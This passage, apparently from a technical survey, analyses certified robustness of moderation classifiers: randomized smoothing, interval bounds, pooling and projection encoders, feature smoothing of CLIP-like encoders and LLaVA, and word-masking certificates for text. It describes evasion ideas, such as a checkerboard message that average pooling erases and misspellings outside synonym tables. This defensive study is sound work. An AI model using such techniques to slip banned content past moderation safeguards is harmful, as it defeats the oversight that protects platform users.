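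The classifier is linear, so smoothing certifies an L2 radius of 0.4 for this image. For a full-size image, this converts to an L-infinity radius of 0.26/255, which is nearly 400 times smaller than the true radius of this classifier, since it uses only one coordinate. The vote share alone cannot certify a larger L-infinity radius, because a classifier that sums every coordinate could have the same share and a true radius of 0.26/255.

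A proof that uses more information can therefore certify more. CertPHash reached a certified no-evasion rate of 100% at 8/255 on 64-by-64 images by computing bounds inside the network, whereas smoothing would have needed an L2 radius of 3.5. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* stays closer to the original method but also measures the vote under a second noise distribution. Under stated assumptions about the base classifier, the two measurements can certify an L2 radius that grows in proportion to √d, which would keep the L-infinity radius constant. *Effects of Exponential Gaussian Distribution* (2024) proves the same growth with better constants for another family of noise. The assumptions matter because Blum and colleagues' theorem rules out any such guarantee that covers every base classifier.

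### How close are a classifier's errors?

High dimension can also limit the classifier itself, whatever the proof method. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, apply a classical theorem called the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. Suppose that inputs follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ in each coordinate, and that the classifier gets a share μ of them wrong, with μ below one half. Then at least half of all inputs lie within

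−σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

of an error.

The theorem holds because, among all sets of errors with the same μ, a half-space leaves the smallest share of the distribution within a distance t of an error. That share is Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + t/σ), which reaches one half when t equals the distance above.

For a standard Gaussian distribution (σ = 1) and errors on 0.1% of inputs, the median distance to an error is 3.1, and 99.9% of inputs are within 6.2 of one. Neither distance depends on d, but the length of a typical input is √d, or 388 for a full-size image, so a change of 3.1 is less than 1% of the input's length. Lowering the error rate increases these distances very slowly. Doubling the median distance to 6.2 would require an error rate of about 3 in 10 billion.

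Ford and colleagues tested the relationship on noisy copies of an image, which follow a Gaussian distribution even though real images do not. For five classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error they found was close to the maximum the theorem allows. Adversarial training increased this distance mainly by reducing errors under noise.

In one example, an ImageNet classifier mistook 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda picture for a miniature poodle at a noise level of 0.08. If those errors filled a half-space, the nearest would be at an L2 distance of 0.246 from the clean image. An attack targeting the same wrong label found an error at 0.189, and an attack that allowed any wrong label found one at 0.024. We would therefore expect small adversarial perturbations to exist for a classifier that makes occasional mistakes under noise, even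 if its decision boundary is not strange.

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied a task with a known ideal answer. The classifier must identify which of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, a point lies on. They proved that if it misclassifies a fraction μ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most of order Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√d, where d is the dimension. In 500 dimensions, they trained a network that made no mistakes on 20 million random points, but an attack restricted to the inner sphere still found errors at an average distance of 0.18. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

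This theorem applies only to classifiers that make errors, and a perfect classifier exists for the spheres. A simpler network with quadratic units learned an error-free boundary when given unlimited training points. With only a million, it made errors that were too rare to appear in the test sample but easy for an attack to find. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) uses the distances between data points to construct a classifier for the spheres that stays nearly perfect under attack. A moderation classifier always makes some errors, so the theorem is relevant to it to the extent that the geometry of real images resembles that of these examples.

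### Are attacks on images inevitable?

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, prove a result that applies even to a perfect classifier. Images are points in a cube, since every coordinate runs from 0 to 1. Let U be the highest density that a class of images reaches anywhere in the cube, where 1 is the density of images spread evenly over all of it. Suppose that the classifier assigns at most half of the cube's volume to this class. Then a random image from the class is either misclassified or within an L2 distance ε of an image with a different label, with probability at least

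1 − U × exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

The published theorem has 2π in the exponent. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) correct this to π, based on the theorem's proof, in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*.

In moderation, the class with at most half of the volume is probably the banned one, because nearly every point in the cube looks like television static, which a sensible classifier allows. If banned images were spread evenly over the cube (U = 1), at least 99.3% of them would either be misclassified already or could be made to evade the classifier with a change of L2 norm 1.

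Banned images are far from evenly spread, and the bound quickly becomes vacuous as the spread becomes less even. At ε = 1, it gives a positive probability only if U is below about 145, but a class whose images use only half of the range in eight coordinates has a density of at least 2⁸ = 256. At ε = 10, using half the range in about 460 of the 150,528 coordinates is enough to make the bound vacuous. Neighbouring pixels in real pictures have similar values, which restricts the images far more than this.

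For L-infinity alterations, the theorem is weak even for evenly spread images, because the bound is the same as for L2 and is uninformative when ε is a few brightness levels. Shafahi and colleagues explain that a better proof could not strengthen the bound much, because some ways of dividing the cube nearly match it. One example is the classifier that uses only the first colour value. For half of all points in the cube, that value is at least 0.25 from the threshold, however many other coordinates there are.

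Shafahi and colleagues also prove that adding pixels does not necessarily make a task more vulnerable. They enlarge the MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a b-by-b block of copies. If every classifier for the small digits is open to attacks of L2 size ε on some share of images, then every classifier for the enlarged digits is open to attacks of size bε on the same share, and the reverse also holds. The change per pixel is the same. In their experiments, ordinary training produced more fragile classifiers for the larger digits, but adversarially trained classifiers followed the predicted scaling. CIFAR-10 classifiers were far easier to attack than classifiers for digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels, although both kinds of image have about 3,100 coordinates. They conclude that the complexity of the images matters more than their dimension.

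*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) turns this exception into a general condition. If some classifier has an error rate of at most δ under all L2 alterations up to ε, then at least one class must have a share 1 − δ of its images inside a region with volume at most C × exp(−dε), where d is the number of input dimensions and C is the volume the classifier assigns to that class. This condition is fairly mild, because shortening a box by about 10% along every axis multiplies its volume by exp(−0.1d), which for a full-size image is a number with more than 6,000 zeros after the decimal point.

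A small volume is necessary for robustness but not sufficient, because two classes could occupy the same small region. Pal and colleagues therefore also require the regions to be separated. If at least a share 1 − δ of each class's images lie in that class's region, and at most a share γ lie within 2ε of another class's region, then a classifier exists with an error rate of at most δ + γ under attack. This agrees with the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues, which is informative only when the images are spread out. Pal and colleagues' result proves that a robust classifier exists under these conditions but gives no general method for finding it.

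Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured the volume that real classes occupy by fitting a box to each class, aligned with the main directions in which its images vary. In a collection of vegetable-seed photographs, the average side of the box (a geometric mean) was about 0.45 at 32 by 32 pixels and 0.05 at 96 by 96. With volumes this small, the inevitability bound gives no information about alterations of realistic size.

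The exact figures are less certain than the conclusion. Each seed category had only 300 photographs, so the researchers generated 100 altered versions of each photograph to get more images than the 27,648 dimensions at the largest image size. Images made from so few originals probably fill less space than the real class does. A box around the whole seed collection was also small, with an average side of about 0.10, so much of the effect comes from how photographs in general differ from random noise. The measurement does not show that the classes are far enough apart for a robust classifier to exist.

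They then attacked 192 networks, which covered three image datasets, four resolutions, four architectures and four training or defence methods. Attacks needed smaller changes per pixel as the resolution rose. For a classifier built on CLIP features and trained on the seed photographs, the typical change per coordinate that was enough for attacks to succeed on 90% of images fell from 0.34/255 at 64 by 64 pixels to 0.11/255 at 400 by 400.

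The trend is different in L2 terms. Multiplying these figures by √d gives L2 sizes of about 0.15 and 0.29, so the total alteration nearly doubled. If the larger photographs had been simple enlargements, it would have grown more than sixfold. The networks therefore gained some L2 robustness from the extra pixels, but much less than the scaling for enlarged digits predicts.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the images or the design of the networks. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) gives some theoretical support for the networks' role by proving that nearby errors exist for convolutional networks with random weights. No one has yet proved that moderation of full-size images has to be fragile or shown experimentally that it can be robust.

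### Interval bounds and the number of inputs

Interval bounds avoid the conversion from L2, but they have a √d of their own. Under the IBP rule for linear layers, a unit whose inputs each have radius ε has an output radius of

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|),

where the w's are the weights and n is the number of inputs. Networks usually start training with random weights of typical size 1/√n, because this keeps the output at a steady scale however many inputs there are. The sum then has n terms of about 1/√n each and grows as √n. If the weights follow a bell curve, it comes to about 0.8√n.

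For a unit connected to all 150,528 coordinates of a full-size image, the output radius would be about 310ε. The interval is exact for a single linear layer, so changing every coordinate by one brightness level could move the output by 1.2, which is more than its typical value for an ordinary picture. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel and move the output by only about 0.004.

The overestimation that builds up from layer to layer also depends on the size of the layers. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (2021) calculates that under Xavier initialisation, a common way of setting the starting weights, a layer with n inputs widens the intervals by a factor of √n/4, or 45 for a fully connected layer with 32,768 inputs. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) compares the intervals with the true output ranges in networks without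 ReLUs. At the start of training, with two layers and 500 units between them, the true range is on average 5.6% as wide as the interval. The ratio multiplies with depth, so with six layers of at least that width it is at most 0.056³, or about 0.02%.

The n in these formulas is the number of inputs to a unit, which may be far smaller than the number of values in the image. A convolutional unit applied to a 3 by 3 patch of colour pixels has 27 inputs whatever the size of the image, which is one reason small convolutional networks suit interval methods. The later layers still have to combine information from the whole image.

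Certified training removes much of the excess width, so the √n at the start of training is not a permanent limit. But certified training cannot make a classifier robust if the classifier relies on patterns that are too faint. Suppose a unit detects a pattern that makes each of n pixels brighter or darker by an amount a. The pattern contributes a × (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) to the unit's output, and an attacker can subtract ε times the same sum. If a is larger than ε, part of the signal remains regardless of the number of pixels. If a is smaller, the attacker can erase the pattern, so a classifier that relies on it is not robust at that radius and cannot be certified.

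## Can a different image representation raise the certified radius?

Moderation systems usually shrink an uploaded image before classifying it, and some also turn it into the internal features of a large pretrained network. Since the number of coordinates limits the radius that smoothing can certify, a smaller representation might allow a larger one. But the attacker alters the upload, so a radius certified for the representation is of little use until the operator converts it into a radius for the upload.

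### The conversion rule

Zeng, Su and Huang (2021), in *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders*, state the rule for an encoder, which here means any map from the upload to the representation. Suppose the encoder never increases the distance between two images by more than a factor L, and a certificate for the representation holds up to radius r. The decision on the upload then stays the same for every alteration smaller than

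r/L.

The proof is that an alteration smaller than r/L moves the representation by less than L × r/L = r, and the certificate covers every change to the representation smaller than r.

A large radius in the representation may only reflect a change of scale. If an encoder doubles every pixel value, the classifier tolerates twice the noise and its radius doubles, but L is 2, so converting the radius back to pixels cancels the gain. Zeng and colleagues point out that this holds in general, because any encoder with a factor of L is equivalent to multiplying the image by L and then applying an encoder with a factor of 1. An encoder achieves a real gain only if it shrinks the attacker's changes more than it shrinks the differences the classifier relies on.

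The rule matters only when the system adds noise after the encoder. If the system adds noise to the upload before encoding it, the encoder counts as part of the base classifier, as a denoiser does, and the certified radius applies directly to the upload.

### Averaging blocks of pixels

Average pooling, the simplest encoder, replaces each k by k block of pixels with its average. If every pixel in a block changes by a, the L2 size of the change is ka, but the average changes only by a. No other change of the same L2 size changes the average more, so the encoder's Lipschitz constant is L = 1/k. A certified radius of r on the small image therefore gives a certified radius of kr on the original.

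Reducing a 224-by-224 image to 56 by 56 gives k = 4. Suppose that at a noise level of 0.5, 99% of the noisy copies get the same label at either size. Smoothing the full-size image then certifies an L2 radius of 1.16, which guarantees robustness to changes of up to 0.76/255 per coordinate. Smoothing the small image also certifies a radius of 1.16, but this converts to a radius four times as large on the full-size image, 4.65, or 3.1/255 per coordinate.

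However, equal reliability is a demanding assumption. Cohen and colleagues show a photograph of a hummingbird at both sizes with noise of level 0.5. The bird is easy to recognise in the large version but not in the small one. Averaging 4-by-4 blocks cuts the level of independent noise to a quarter, so adding noise of level 0.5 to the small image has the same effect as adding noise of level 2.0 to the large image and then pooling it.

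Cohen and colleagues use this equivalence to argue that larger images tolerate more noise, but it also limits what pooling can achieve. A 56-pixel classifier at noise level 0.5 is one way of classifying full-size images at noise level 2.0, so it cannot beat the best possible full-size classifier at that level. The best of the three systems that Shpilevskiy and colleagues tested at noise level 2.0 classified only 32% of ImageNet photographs correctly. Somebody may find a better system, but pooling adds no information that a full-size classifier lacks. In practice, pooling helps because a network with one-sixteenth as many inputs takes less computation to run and may be easier to train for heavy noise.

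Pooling can still raise an image's certified radius when its noisy copies agree less often. If 99% of the full-size noisy copies agree, the pooled version has the same radius at 72% agreement, because Φ⁻¹(0.72) is about a quarter of Φ⁻¹(0.99). The radius could increase a lot for images whose content fills the frame, but images that depend on fine detail may lose their certificate or get the wrong label.

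Average pooling leaves an L-infinity certified radius unchanged, because if each pixel value changes by at most ε, the average also changes by at most ε. This is useful for the certified hash of Yang and colleagues, whose proofs cover the 64-by-64 image that the network receives. If a platform produces that image by averaging blocks of pixels, an L-infinity radius of 8/255 on the small image also holds for the full-size upload.

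Other ways of shrinking an image have different factors. Keeping one pixel from each block and discarding the rest has an L2 factor of 1, because an attacker can put the whole alteration into the pixels that are kept. Bicubic resizing, which is common in image software, gives some pixels negative weights. One common version uses the weights −1/16, 9/16, 9/16 and −1/16 halfway between pixels, which gives an L-infinity factor of 1.25 in each direction, or about 1.56 for a two-dimensional image. An operator therefore has to know exactly how the system resizes uploads before quoting a certificate for them.

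### What moderation loses at low resolution

Object-recognition benchmarks mostly test whether a classifier can identify the main subject of a picture, which is often still recognizable when the picture is blurred. A moderation decision may depend on a small detail, such as a caption or a badge. Letters eight pixels high in a 224 by 224 image become two pixels high when the image is reduced to 56 by 56, which is too small to read. A classifier that sees only the reduced image would miss a slur written in letters of that size.

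Pooling also lets an attacker hide content from the classifier. It removes any pattern that averages to zero within every block, however strong the pattern is. Somebody could write a message in patches of fine checkerboard, with each lighter pixel balanced by a darker one. A person would see the patches, but the pooled image would not change. Formally, the classifier is robust to this alteration, even though the message has turned an allowed picture into a banned one.

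An operator could limit the damage by running two classifiers, one on the small image and one on the full-size image, and flagging an upload if either flags it. If the small-image classifier flags an upload with a converted radius of 4.65, the combined system keeps flagging it up to that radius, whatever the other classifier does. An upload whose banned detail is detectable only at full size gets the smaller full-size radius. The combined system raises more false alarms, since either classifier can cause one, and it certifies an allowed decision only up to the smaller of the two radii.

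### Splitting the image into two halves

In 2024, Xia and colleagues tried to use smaller images without discarding pixels. They divide the image into blocks of 2 by 2 pixels. One sub-image takes the two pixels on one diagonal of each block, and the other takes the remaining two. Each sub-image has half the pixels but still shows the whole scene. The system adds noise to each sub-image, enlarges it to the original size by interpolation, and classifies it with its own network. The final prediction is the class with the highest total share across the two votes. Xia and colleagues call the method dual randomised smoothing, a name that Sun, Mao and Vechev later used for their unrelated method of choosing a noise level for each image.

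Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of noisy copies of the two sub-images that receive the winning label. The certified radius is

R = (σ/√2) × ( Φ⁻¹(p₁) + Φ⁻¹(p₂) ).

For a decision between two classes, the derivation is short. An attacker makes changes of L2 size a in the first sub-image and b in the second. By the half-space argument, the shares fall at worst to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − a/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₂) − b/σ). The winning class loses its majority when these add up to 1, which happens when

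a + b = σ × ( Φ⁻¹(p₁) + Φ⁻¹(p₂) ).

The sub-images share no pixels, so the total size of the alteration is √(a² + b²). For a fixed sum a + b, this is smallest when a and b are equal, which gives the formula.

If both halves are as reliable as the whole image, with p₁ = p₂ = p, the radius is √2 × σ × Φ⁻¹(p), about 1.41 times the ordinary radius. This should be the largest gain possible from splitting, because a half contains less information than the whole, so an equally good classifier should not give the same label to a higher share of its noisy copies. If 99% of the whole image's noisy copies get the same label, each half needs more than 95% for the split to increase the radius.

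Even the factor of √2 may disappear in a fair comparison. Suppose that the two diagonals of every block contain identical pixels, so that each half contains all the information in the image. A full-size classifier could then average the matching pixels and tolerate √2 times as much noise, and ordinary smoothing would reach the same radius. In principle, then, a full-size classifier at a higher noise level could match anything the split achieves, but the split can still help in practice if networks make poor use of neighbouring pixels under noise.

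The experiments compare ordinary smoothing at noise levels of 0.25 and 0.5 with half-image smoothing at 0.18 and 0.36, which are smaller by a factor of √2. The table gives the percentage certified accuracy for ordinary smoothing, then for half-image smoothing, using whichever noise level gives the higher accuracy at each radius. Consistency training penalises a network for giving different outputs for noisy copies of the same image.

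| Dataset and training | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, noisy images | 76.2 / 83.4 | 42.4 / 50.2 | 22.2 / 24.7 | 9.9 / 10.5 |
| CIFAR-10, consistency | 75.5 / 77.8 | 57.2 / 59.2 | 36.3 / 37.2 | 25.0 / 26.7 |
| ImageNet, noisy images | 67.0 / 70.6 | 48.4 / 52.0 | 38.0 / 38.4 | 28.4 / 25.4 |
| ImageNet, consistency | 64.8 / 69.2 | 54.0 / 58.4 | 42.2 / 44.1 | 35.0 / 35.2 |

The gains are largest at small radii and mostly disappear at radius 1.5. On ImageNet, where the test used 500 photographs, the gains at radius 0.5 are 18 and 22 images. Part of the improvement may come from using two voting networks instead of one. The method also needs twice as many network runs for the same number of noisy copies.

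Xia and colleagues report their largest ImageNet gain with a diffusion denoiser, from 46.2% to 53.4% at radius 0.5, but their theorem does not cover that result. The proof requires each vote to depend on only one sub-image, whereas this version recombines the two noisy halves before denoising, so a change in one half can affect both votes. They justify this step by arguing that attacks on the classifier have little influence on the denoiser, which is an unproven assumption about attackers.

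The paper also lists accuracies at radius 2.0 for noise levels of up to 0.5. Ordinary smoothing scores zero there, while half-image smoothing reaches 21.0% on ImageNet with noisy training images. Ordinary smoothing scores zero because the sample count caps its radius at about 1.9 for these noise levels. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues had already certified 19% at radius 2.0 using ordinary smoothing with a noise level of 1.0.

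### Keeping only the main directions

Natural images vary far more in some directions than in others. Overall brightness differs a lot between photographs, for example, but they almost never contain a pixel-by-pixel checkerboard. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which a collection of images varies most. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi, 2023) uses it to build an encoder that keeps only those directions. The system adds noise to the remaining coordinates, rebuilds an image from them and classifies it.

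If the columns of a matrix U are the directions kept, an alteration δ moves the representation by Uᵀδ. A certificate with radius R for the representation therefore covers every alteration with

‖Uᵀδ‖ ≤ R.

In three dimensions with two directions kept, this region would be an infinitely long cylinder around the image. An attacker can move the image any distance along the cylinder without changing the classification, but the guarantee only covers movement up to a distance R from the axis. The shortest distance out of the region is still R, because the projection leaves distances along the kept directions unchanged and L is 1.

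For CIFAR-10, Pfrommer and colleagues kept 450 of 3,072 directions. Ordinary accuracy fell from 87.8% to 85.8%, and the certified radii in the reduced space were similar to those of ordinary smoothing. The part of the certified region with valid pixel values had a median volume at least 10¹²⁰² times as large as with ordinary smoothing.

That increase in volume overstates the gain in robustness. In 3,072 dimensions, doubling a ball's radius multiplies its volume by about 10⁹²⁵, and a ball with the enlarged volume would have a radius only about 2.5 times as large. The added volume also lies entirely in directions that the encoder ignores. An attacker looking for the smallest successful alteration will use the other directions, where the guarantee has not improved.

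Ordinary networks are nevertheless vulnerable to changes in the directions the projection discards. Pfrommer and colleagues attacked an unprotected classifier using only these directions, and they succeeded about as often as an unrestricted attack when they allowed changes roughly four times as large per pixel. The projection provably blocks attacks confined to these directions. It suits a platform whose attackers mostly add fine-grained noise, but like pooling, it can cause a moderation classifier to miss a small caption, since much of the caption may lie in the discarded directions.

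Pooling is a projection of this kind followed by division by k. For each block and colour, the projection keeps only the direction that changes all the block's pixels equally. A noise level of 0.5 in the small image is equivalent to a level of 0.5k before the division, which accounts for the whole factor of k in the radius.

### Frequencies and rounded values

An image can also be represented as a sum of wave patterns of different frequencies, as in JPEG compression. The usual method, the discrete cosine transform, rotates the coordinates, so it preserves L2 distances. Gaussian noise is distributed the same way in every direction, so adding it to the frequency coefficients is equivalent to adding it to the pixels, and the certified radius does not change. Dropping a fixed set of high frequencies gives another projection, whose certified region is a cylinder.

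Keeping the strongest frequencies of each image is riskier, because a tiny alteration can change which frequencies are kept. Pfrommer and colleagues report that a 2018 defence used this selection against attackers who change a few pixels. The defence had no certificate, and attacks later designed for it broke it.

Rounding pixel values to fewer levels can magnify small alterations. Suppose a system reduces the 256 brightness levels to 16 by grouping them in sixteens. A change of one level has no effect on most values, but it can push a value at the edge of a group into the next one, which changes the rounded value by 16 of the original levels. If brightness values are evenly spread, an attacker who may change every value by one level can cause this in about one eighth of them. The L2 size of the alteration then grows by a factor of 16 × √(1/8), or about 5.7.

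Rounding has no finite Lipschitz constant L, since two almost equal values can land a full step apart. A step of s can turn a change of at most ε into one of at most ε + s, so an L-infinity certificate of radius r on the rounded image guarantees only r − s on the unrounded one. With steps of 16/255, a certificate of 8/255 on the rounded image guarantees nothing for the upload. With ordinary 8-bit steps, it still guarantees 7/255, so a platform that averages blocks and then stores whole brightness levels loses one level of certified radius. Smoothing avoids this loss if the system adds the noise before rounding.

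### Smoothing learned features

A neural network's features might separate banned from allowed images better than pixels do, but ordinary networks have no small known value of L. Zeng and colleagues therefore build the first part of the network, the encoder, from layers that never increase L2 distances. They use orthogonal convolutions, which preserve the length of their input, and an activation function that sorts values instead of setting some of them to zero. The encoder's L is therefore 1, so a radius certified for the features applies unchanged to the image.

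The method was designed to save time, and it does, because the noisy copies pass only through the later layers. On CIFAR-10 at a noise level of 0.5, certifying one image took 7.8 seconds instead of 12.7. The average certified radius fell from 0.564 to 0.533, and accuracy fell from 68.2% to 66.7%. On ImageNet the time roughly halved, while the average radius was 9% to 19% smaller, depending on the noise level.

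Making the distance-preserving part deeper sped up certification further but also reduced robustness further. When it covered 13 of the CIFAR-10 network's 18 layers, the average radius at noise level 0.5 was 0.485. Zeng and colleagues suggest that such layers are hard to train and limit what the network can express. The paper gives the features 32,768 values, more than the image's 3,072 pixel values. The results were still close to those of ordinary smoothing, which fits the earlier finding that the number of coordinates does not by itself limit an L2 radius.

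The size of such encoders is no longer an obvious obstacle, since *LipNeXt* (2026) scales networks with a built-in limit on L to billions of parameters. Such networks can also certify decisions without noise, and *LipNeXt* argues that even smoothing's 0.1% failure probability is too high for security-critical uses.

Other recent work with learned representations accounts for the encoder's sensitivity only partly or not at all. *Interpretable but Fragile* (2026) studies bird classifiers that first predict readable concepts, such as wing colour, and then the species. It adds noise at levels from 0.01 to 0.30 in a latent space, a compressed code for images, and reports the average certified radius in that space. An ordinary network generally had larger radii than the concept-based one. But these radii cover changes to the code, so they would protect uploads only with a bound on how far a change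 in the pixels can move the code.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) includes the encoder's slope, but only at the image itself. It calculates the vote as if the features changed linearly with the noise, which can be badly wrong. For example, if a feature equals ReLU(100 × (x − 0.51)) and the pixel x is 0.50, the slope is zero, so the approximation predicts that noise has no effect. But noise that raises x to 0.52 changes the feature from 0 to 1.

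The paper's comparison suggests that the approximation fails in this way. On CIFAR-10, with a noise level of 0.5 and networks trained without noise, ordinary sampling certified 0.8% of images at radius 0.5, while the new calculation certified 81.1%. Ordinary sampling counts the network's real votes on 100,000 noisy copies, so its estimate of the vote is nearly exact. The higher figure cannot describe the same vote, so it is not a certificate for the smoothed network. The paper's error theorem covers only the step from the approximate scores to the vote, which comes after the straight-line assumption.

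### Certifying features with noise on the pixels

*Feature-Space Smoothing* (January 2026) certifies the features of existing encoders such as CLIP without needing to know L. It adds noise to the pixels, runs the encoder on each noisy copy and averages the resulting features. The certificate concerns the cosine similarity between two feature vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

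Let c be the average similarity between the features of the clean image and those of its noisy copies, and let S = (1 + c)/2, which runs from 0 to 1. For every alteration of L2 size at most ε, as long as ε is below σΦ⁻¹(S), the similarity between the clean features and the smoothed features of the altered image is at least

2Φ( Φ⁻¹(S) − ε/σ ) − 1.

If c is 0.8 and the noise level is 0.5, then S is 0.9. An alteration of size 0.25 cannot lower the similarity below 0.57, and the similarity stays above 0.5 for alterations of size up to 0.30.

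The bound rests on the same result for averaged scores as ordinary smoothing. *Lipschitz Thinking* describes smoothing as a way to limit L with noise instead of through the network's design. The encoder itself may be arbitrarily sensitive, because averaging limits how sensitive the averaged score is.

Pretrained encoders are not very stable under noise, so the method adds a small denoiser before the encoder and a correction network after it, leaving the encoder unchanged. The table shows the average radius within which the similarity stays above 0.5, without and with these additions, at a noise level of 0.5. The last two columns give the percentage certified accuracy on photographs from 50 ImageNet categories, first with feature smoothing and then with ordinary smoothing. Both use the encoder with the additions.

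| Encoder | Radius without additions | Radius with additions | Accuracy at 0.5 | Accuracy at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.101 | 0.455 | 72.6 / 73.3 | 50.0 / 53.0 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.134 | 0.514 | 81.3 / 80.9 | 64.0 / 67.6 |
| EVA-CLIP | 0.009 | 0.363 | 71.3 / 71.0 | 57.3 / 54.5 |

Feature smoothing does about as well as ordinary smoothing, with no clear gain in radius. Its advantage is that a platform could compute the features once with a smoothed encoder and compare them with descriptions of many kinds of banned content, although each decision would need its own proof.

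That proof depends on the margin between the competing descriptions. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.30 to the description of a banned category and 0.20 to a harmless one, and the two descriptions have a similarity of 0.8 to each other. The paper's formula for the similarity that the altered image has to retain gives

√( 1 − (0.30 − 0.20)² / (2 × (1 − 0.8)) ) = 0.987.

An image with c = 0.8 would get no certificate. The experiments on matching photographs to captions show the same difficulty, because many captions fit a photograph almost equally well. SigLIP 2 ranked a correct caption first for 67.7% of photographs without noise, but at a noise level of 0.25, only 20.6% had a certificate at radius 0.25. Closely related moderation categories, such as medical nudity and pornography, could have similarly thin margins.

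Attacks give some idea of how much the certified radius could still rise. For CLIP with the additions, the strongest attack pushed the similarity below 0.5 on 2% of images at L2 size 2 and on almost 95% at size 8. The average certified radius of 0.455 is therefore well below the size at which known attacks begin to work.

The paper also tests smoothed encoders inside chatbots that read images. An attack that changed pixels by up to 16/255 reduced LLaVA's captioning accuracy from 92% to 1%, and smoothing with the additions restored it to 63%. This result is experimental evidence, not a guarantee, because the defence used only eight noisy copies and attacks of this size are far outside the certified radii.

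The noise is added to the pixels, so the radius needs no conversion, but the method has the same dimension limit as ordinary smoothing. If CLIP's average radius of 0.455 is spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, each coordinate can change by about 0.3 of a brightness level. Adding the noise to the features instead would avoid having to recognise noisy pictures, but the proof would need a bound on L for the encoder, which pretrained encoders such as CLIP lack.

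## How many edits to a text can smoothing and deletion certify?

Smoothing can certify a text classifier against changes to a handful of words. On a benchmark of emails averaging 228 words, at least half of the messages are guaranteed to keep their correct label, spam or not spam, after any six single-word edits, with almost no loss of accuracy. On news items averaging 38 words, the guarantee covers three edits. A method without random sampling can certify a filter for harmful prompts against 20 or more added tokens (words or pieces of words), but not against other edits.

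Gaussian noise works for pixels but has no direct counterpart for words. Slightly brightening a pixel gives nearly the same pixel, but a computer stores a word as a position in a vocabulary list, where neighboring words may be unrelated. Texts also vary in length, so inserting one word at the start shifts all the others. Noise for text therefore has to swap, hide or remove whole words. The proofs work because the original and altered texts often produce the same noisy copy, and the base classifier must give identical copies the same label.

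### Swapping words for synonyms

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) replaces every word with one chosen at random from a list of up to 100 related words, then takes a majority vote of the classifier's predictions on many such copies. Its guarantee covers only attacks that swap words for synonyms from a known table.

If "awful" and "terrible" have the same list of replacements, swapping one for the other leaves the mixture of noisy copies unchanged, so it cannot affect the vote. If the two lists share 90% of their entries, the swap can lower the vote by at most 10 percentage points. The overlaps multiply when the attacker changes several words. With three such swaps, the overlap is 0.9³ ≈ 0.73, so the vote can fall by at most 27 points, and a text stays flagged if more than 77% of its copies were flagged before the attack.

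Using the language model BERT, Ye and colleagues certified 87.35% of test film reviews from IMDB, even against an attacker who can swap every word that has a synonym. A published attack had cut the accuracy of an unprotected BERT from 91% to 20.1%. On Amazon reviews, a smaller network reached a certified accuracy of only 24.9%.

Longer replacement lists overlap more but also distort the text more. With the smaller network on IMDB, lists of 20 words gave 88.5% ordinary accuracy and 65.6% certified accuracy. Lists of 100 raised certified accuracy to 81.2% with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. Lists of 1,000 reduced both to below 68%.

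The guarantee depends on the synonym table, which is a serious weakness for moderation because users can write words that no such table contains, such as "1diot". Ye and colleagues leave attacks with words outside the table to future work.

### Masking words at random

*Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) drops the synonym table. Its method, RanMASK, replaces most of the words in each copy with a mask symbol, runs the base classifier on each masked copy, and takes a vote over the results. The attacker may replace up to r words with anything, including misspellings.

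Take a comment of h words, and keep k of them at random in each copy. If the kept words include none of the r altered ones, the masked copy of the altered comment is identical to the masked copy of the original, so it gets the same vote. The chance of this is

C(h − r, k) / C(h, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Let Δ be 1 minus this chance, which is the share of copies that contain at least one altered word.

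Now let p be the share of the original comment's copies that the base classifier flags. At worst, every copy in the share Δ was flagged before the attack and none is flagged after it. The new share p′ therefore satisfies

p′ ≥ p − Δ,

and the comment stays flagged under a majority vote if p − Δ is above one half. As with images, the system estimates p from a sample and uses a lower confidence bound.

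In a 20-word comment with 5 words kept, every altered word has to be among the 15 masked. The chance of this with three altered words is 15/20 × 14/19 × 13/18 = 0.399.

| Altered words | Chance that no altered word is kept | Largest loss of votes (Δ) | Share of flagged copies needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.250 | above 75.0% |
| 2 | 0.553 | 0.447 | above 94.7% |
| 3 | 0.399 | 0.601 | impossible |

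Keeping five words can thus certify two altered words but not three, even with a unanimous vote. If the system keeps only three words, Δ for three altered words falls to 0.404 and a vote above 90.4% is enough, but the classifier then has to recognise a violation from three words out of 20.

A lower threshold helps here as it does for images. If the system flags a comment when more than 10% of its copies look banned, the condition is p − Δ > 0.1. Keeping five words per copy can then certify up to six altered words, as long as at least 97.1% of the original's copies are flagged. But the lower threshold again makes harmless comments more likely to be flagged. If 5% of a harmless comment's copies are flagged, one altered word could raise the share to as much as 30%, which is above the threshold.

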